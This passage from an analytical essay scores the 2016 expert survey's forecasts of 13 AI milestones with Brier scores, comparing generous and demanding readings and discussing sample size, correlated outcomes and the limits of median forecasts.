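On the generous reading, respondents who gave years did slightly better than someone who always said 50%, with a score close to the 0.21 that Levermore calculated for the same framing in 2023. Respondents who gave probabilities did much worse. They scored 0.35, slightly worse than the 0.33 that random guesses between 0% and 100% would average.

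On the demanding reading, the order of the two groups reverses, and the respondents who supplied probabilities score better. They were more cautious overall, which raises their score when few milestones succeed and lowers it when most do. Their better score is therefore not much evidence that they understood the tasks better.

The fourth column shows the score for a simple average of the two groups' probabilities for each milestone. This average combines both framings, as the aggregate forecast by Grace and colleagues does, so it is arguably the fairest single summary of what respondents believed. It implies 5.9 successes, and its score is within about 0.02 of the always-50% forecaster's on both readings.

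### Which milestones matter most

Novel affects the generous scores most. A 1% forecast for something that happens scores 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1, and Novel alone accounts for a fifth of the fixed-years total. The verdict on Novel is the weakest of the generous ones. If Novel counted as unmet, the fixed-years score would improve from 0.35 to 0.28 and the fixed-probabilities score from 0.22 to 0.16.

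The Top forty milestone has less effect on the scores. Whether it was met depends on how much of "Rubberz" came from the music generator Treblo. Stereogum quotes Treblo's co-founder as saying that someone "appears to have used our model". Fenix Flexin, in a reply quoted by Catlin, says he did not know what the app was until the song was being mixed. Counting the milestone as unmet would improve the fixed-years score to 0.32. It would not change the fixed-probabilities score, because the forecast for this milestone there was 50%.

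A sceptic might reject Novel, Top forty and Taylor, the three generous verdicts with the least direct evidence. Nine milestones would then count as met, and the scores would be 0.26 for fixed years and 0.16 for fixed probabilities.

On the demanding reading, Phone bank and Factoid account for about 40% of the total penalty in the fixed-probabilities score. Respondents gave each a 90% chance, and if AI had met both, the score would be 0.18 instead of 0.30. Counting the two closest calls on this reading, Transcribe and Unkn quest, as met would leave the fixed-probabilities score at 0.30 and lower the fixed-years score only from 0.18 to 0.17.

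Comparing scores can also show whether respondents gained anything by giving different tasks different probabilities. Suppose each group had given all 13 milestones its own average probability, which was 39% for the fixed-years group and 52% for the fixed-probabilities group.

| | Actual forecasts | Same average for every milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-years, generous | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Fixed-years, demanding | 0.18 | 0.17 |
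| Fixed-probabilities, generous | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Fixed-probabilities, demanding | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Giving different tasks different forecasts improved the score in only one case, and only slightly. But this is a poor test of whether respondents knew which tasks were harder, because on each reading only one of the 13 milestones turned out differently from the rest. They did at least consider Rosetta, the one failure on the generous reading, among the hardest.

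### How much difference could a small sample make?

Each median is probably based on roughly 13 to 25 people's answers. With 20 answers, the usual 95% confidence interval for a median runs from the sixth-lowest answer to the sixth-highest. That range could be very broad if opinions varied widely.

However, the errors partly cancel out across 13 milestones. If each median were off by about ten percentage points, some too high and others too low, the Brier scores would typically move by only 0.02 or 0.03. Even Novel's extreme forecast has little effect on the score. If a different dozen or so people had produced a median of 10% instead of 1%, the fixed-years score on the generous reading would have been 0.34 instead of 0.35.

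The choice of reading matters far more, moving the fixed-years score by 0.17 and the fixed-probabilities score by 0.08. Many respondents probably had something between the two readings in mind, but the survey did not record how they understood the questions.

### Why these are not 13 separate tests

If the fixed-years probabilities had been right and the 13 outcomes independent, the chance of 12 or more successes would have been about one in 50,000, and the chance of one or none about one in 100. Either result would seem to prove that the respondents were badly wrong.

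The outcomes were not independent, because seven of the 12 successes under generous scoring (Translate, Phone bank, Essay, Novel and the three question-answering milestones) rest mainly on language models. Many speech and music systems also use transformers. Subtitles is an exception, because Google's experiment with Spanish telephone calls came out three months before the transformer.

As an extreme example, suppose a forecaster in 2016 believes there is an even chance that someone will invent a method that can do all 13 tasks, and that otherwise AI will do none of them. The forecaster should give each task 50%, for an expected total of 6.5. The actual total will be either 13 or 0, so it will be far from 6.5 even if the forecaster is right about the technology.

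Statisticians sometimes express this as an effective number of tests. For N outcomes in which every pair has a correlation of ρ, it is:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the 13 milestone outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 13 / 7, or about two, independent outcomes. Nobody knows the real correlation, but even at 0.2 they would be equivalent to only about four.

The verdicts also share grading rules, so a grader who changes one rule may change several verdicts. Letting a person choose the best result makes Top forty, Taylor and Novel easier to achieve, while judging by current standards makes Essay, Factoid and Open quest harder.

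### A set of forecasts that nobody made

The average respondent saw only one or two of these 13 milestones, so the scores are for forecasts combined from different small groups of people. For example, the people who gave forecasts for novels were mostly not the ones who gave forecasts for telephone banking.

A median can also hide strong disagreement. Suppose five people put a task's chance of success at 5%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 95%. The median is 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the task succeeds. The five people's own scores average 0.41, because in either case two of them are badly wrong and two are nearly right.

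Grace and colleagues hoped that the milestones due within a decade would provide evidence about "the reliability of individual experts", but the published medians cannot provide that evidence. Someone with the original answers could score each respondent, but a score based on one or two of these milestones, or even all four that the person saw, would mostly reflect luck.
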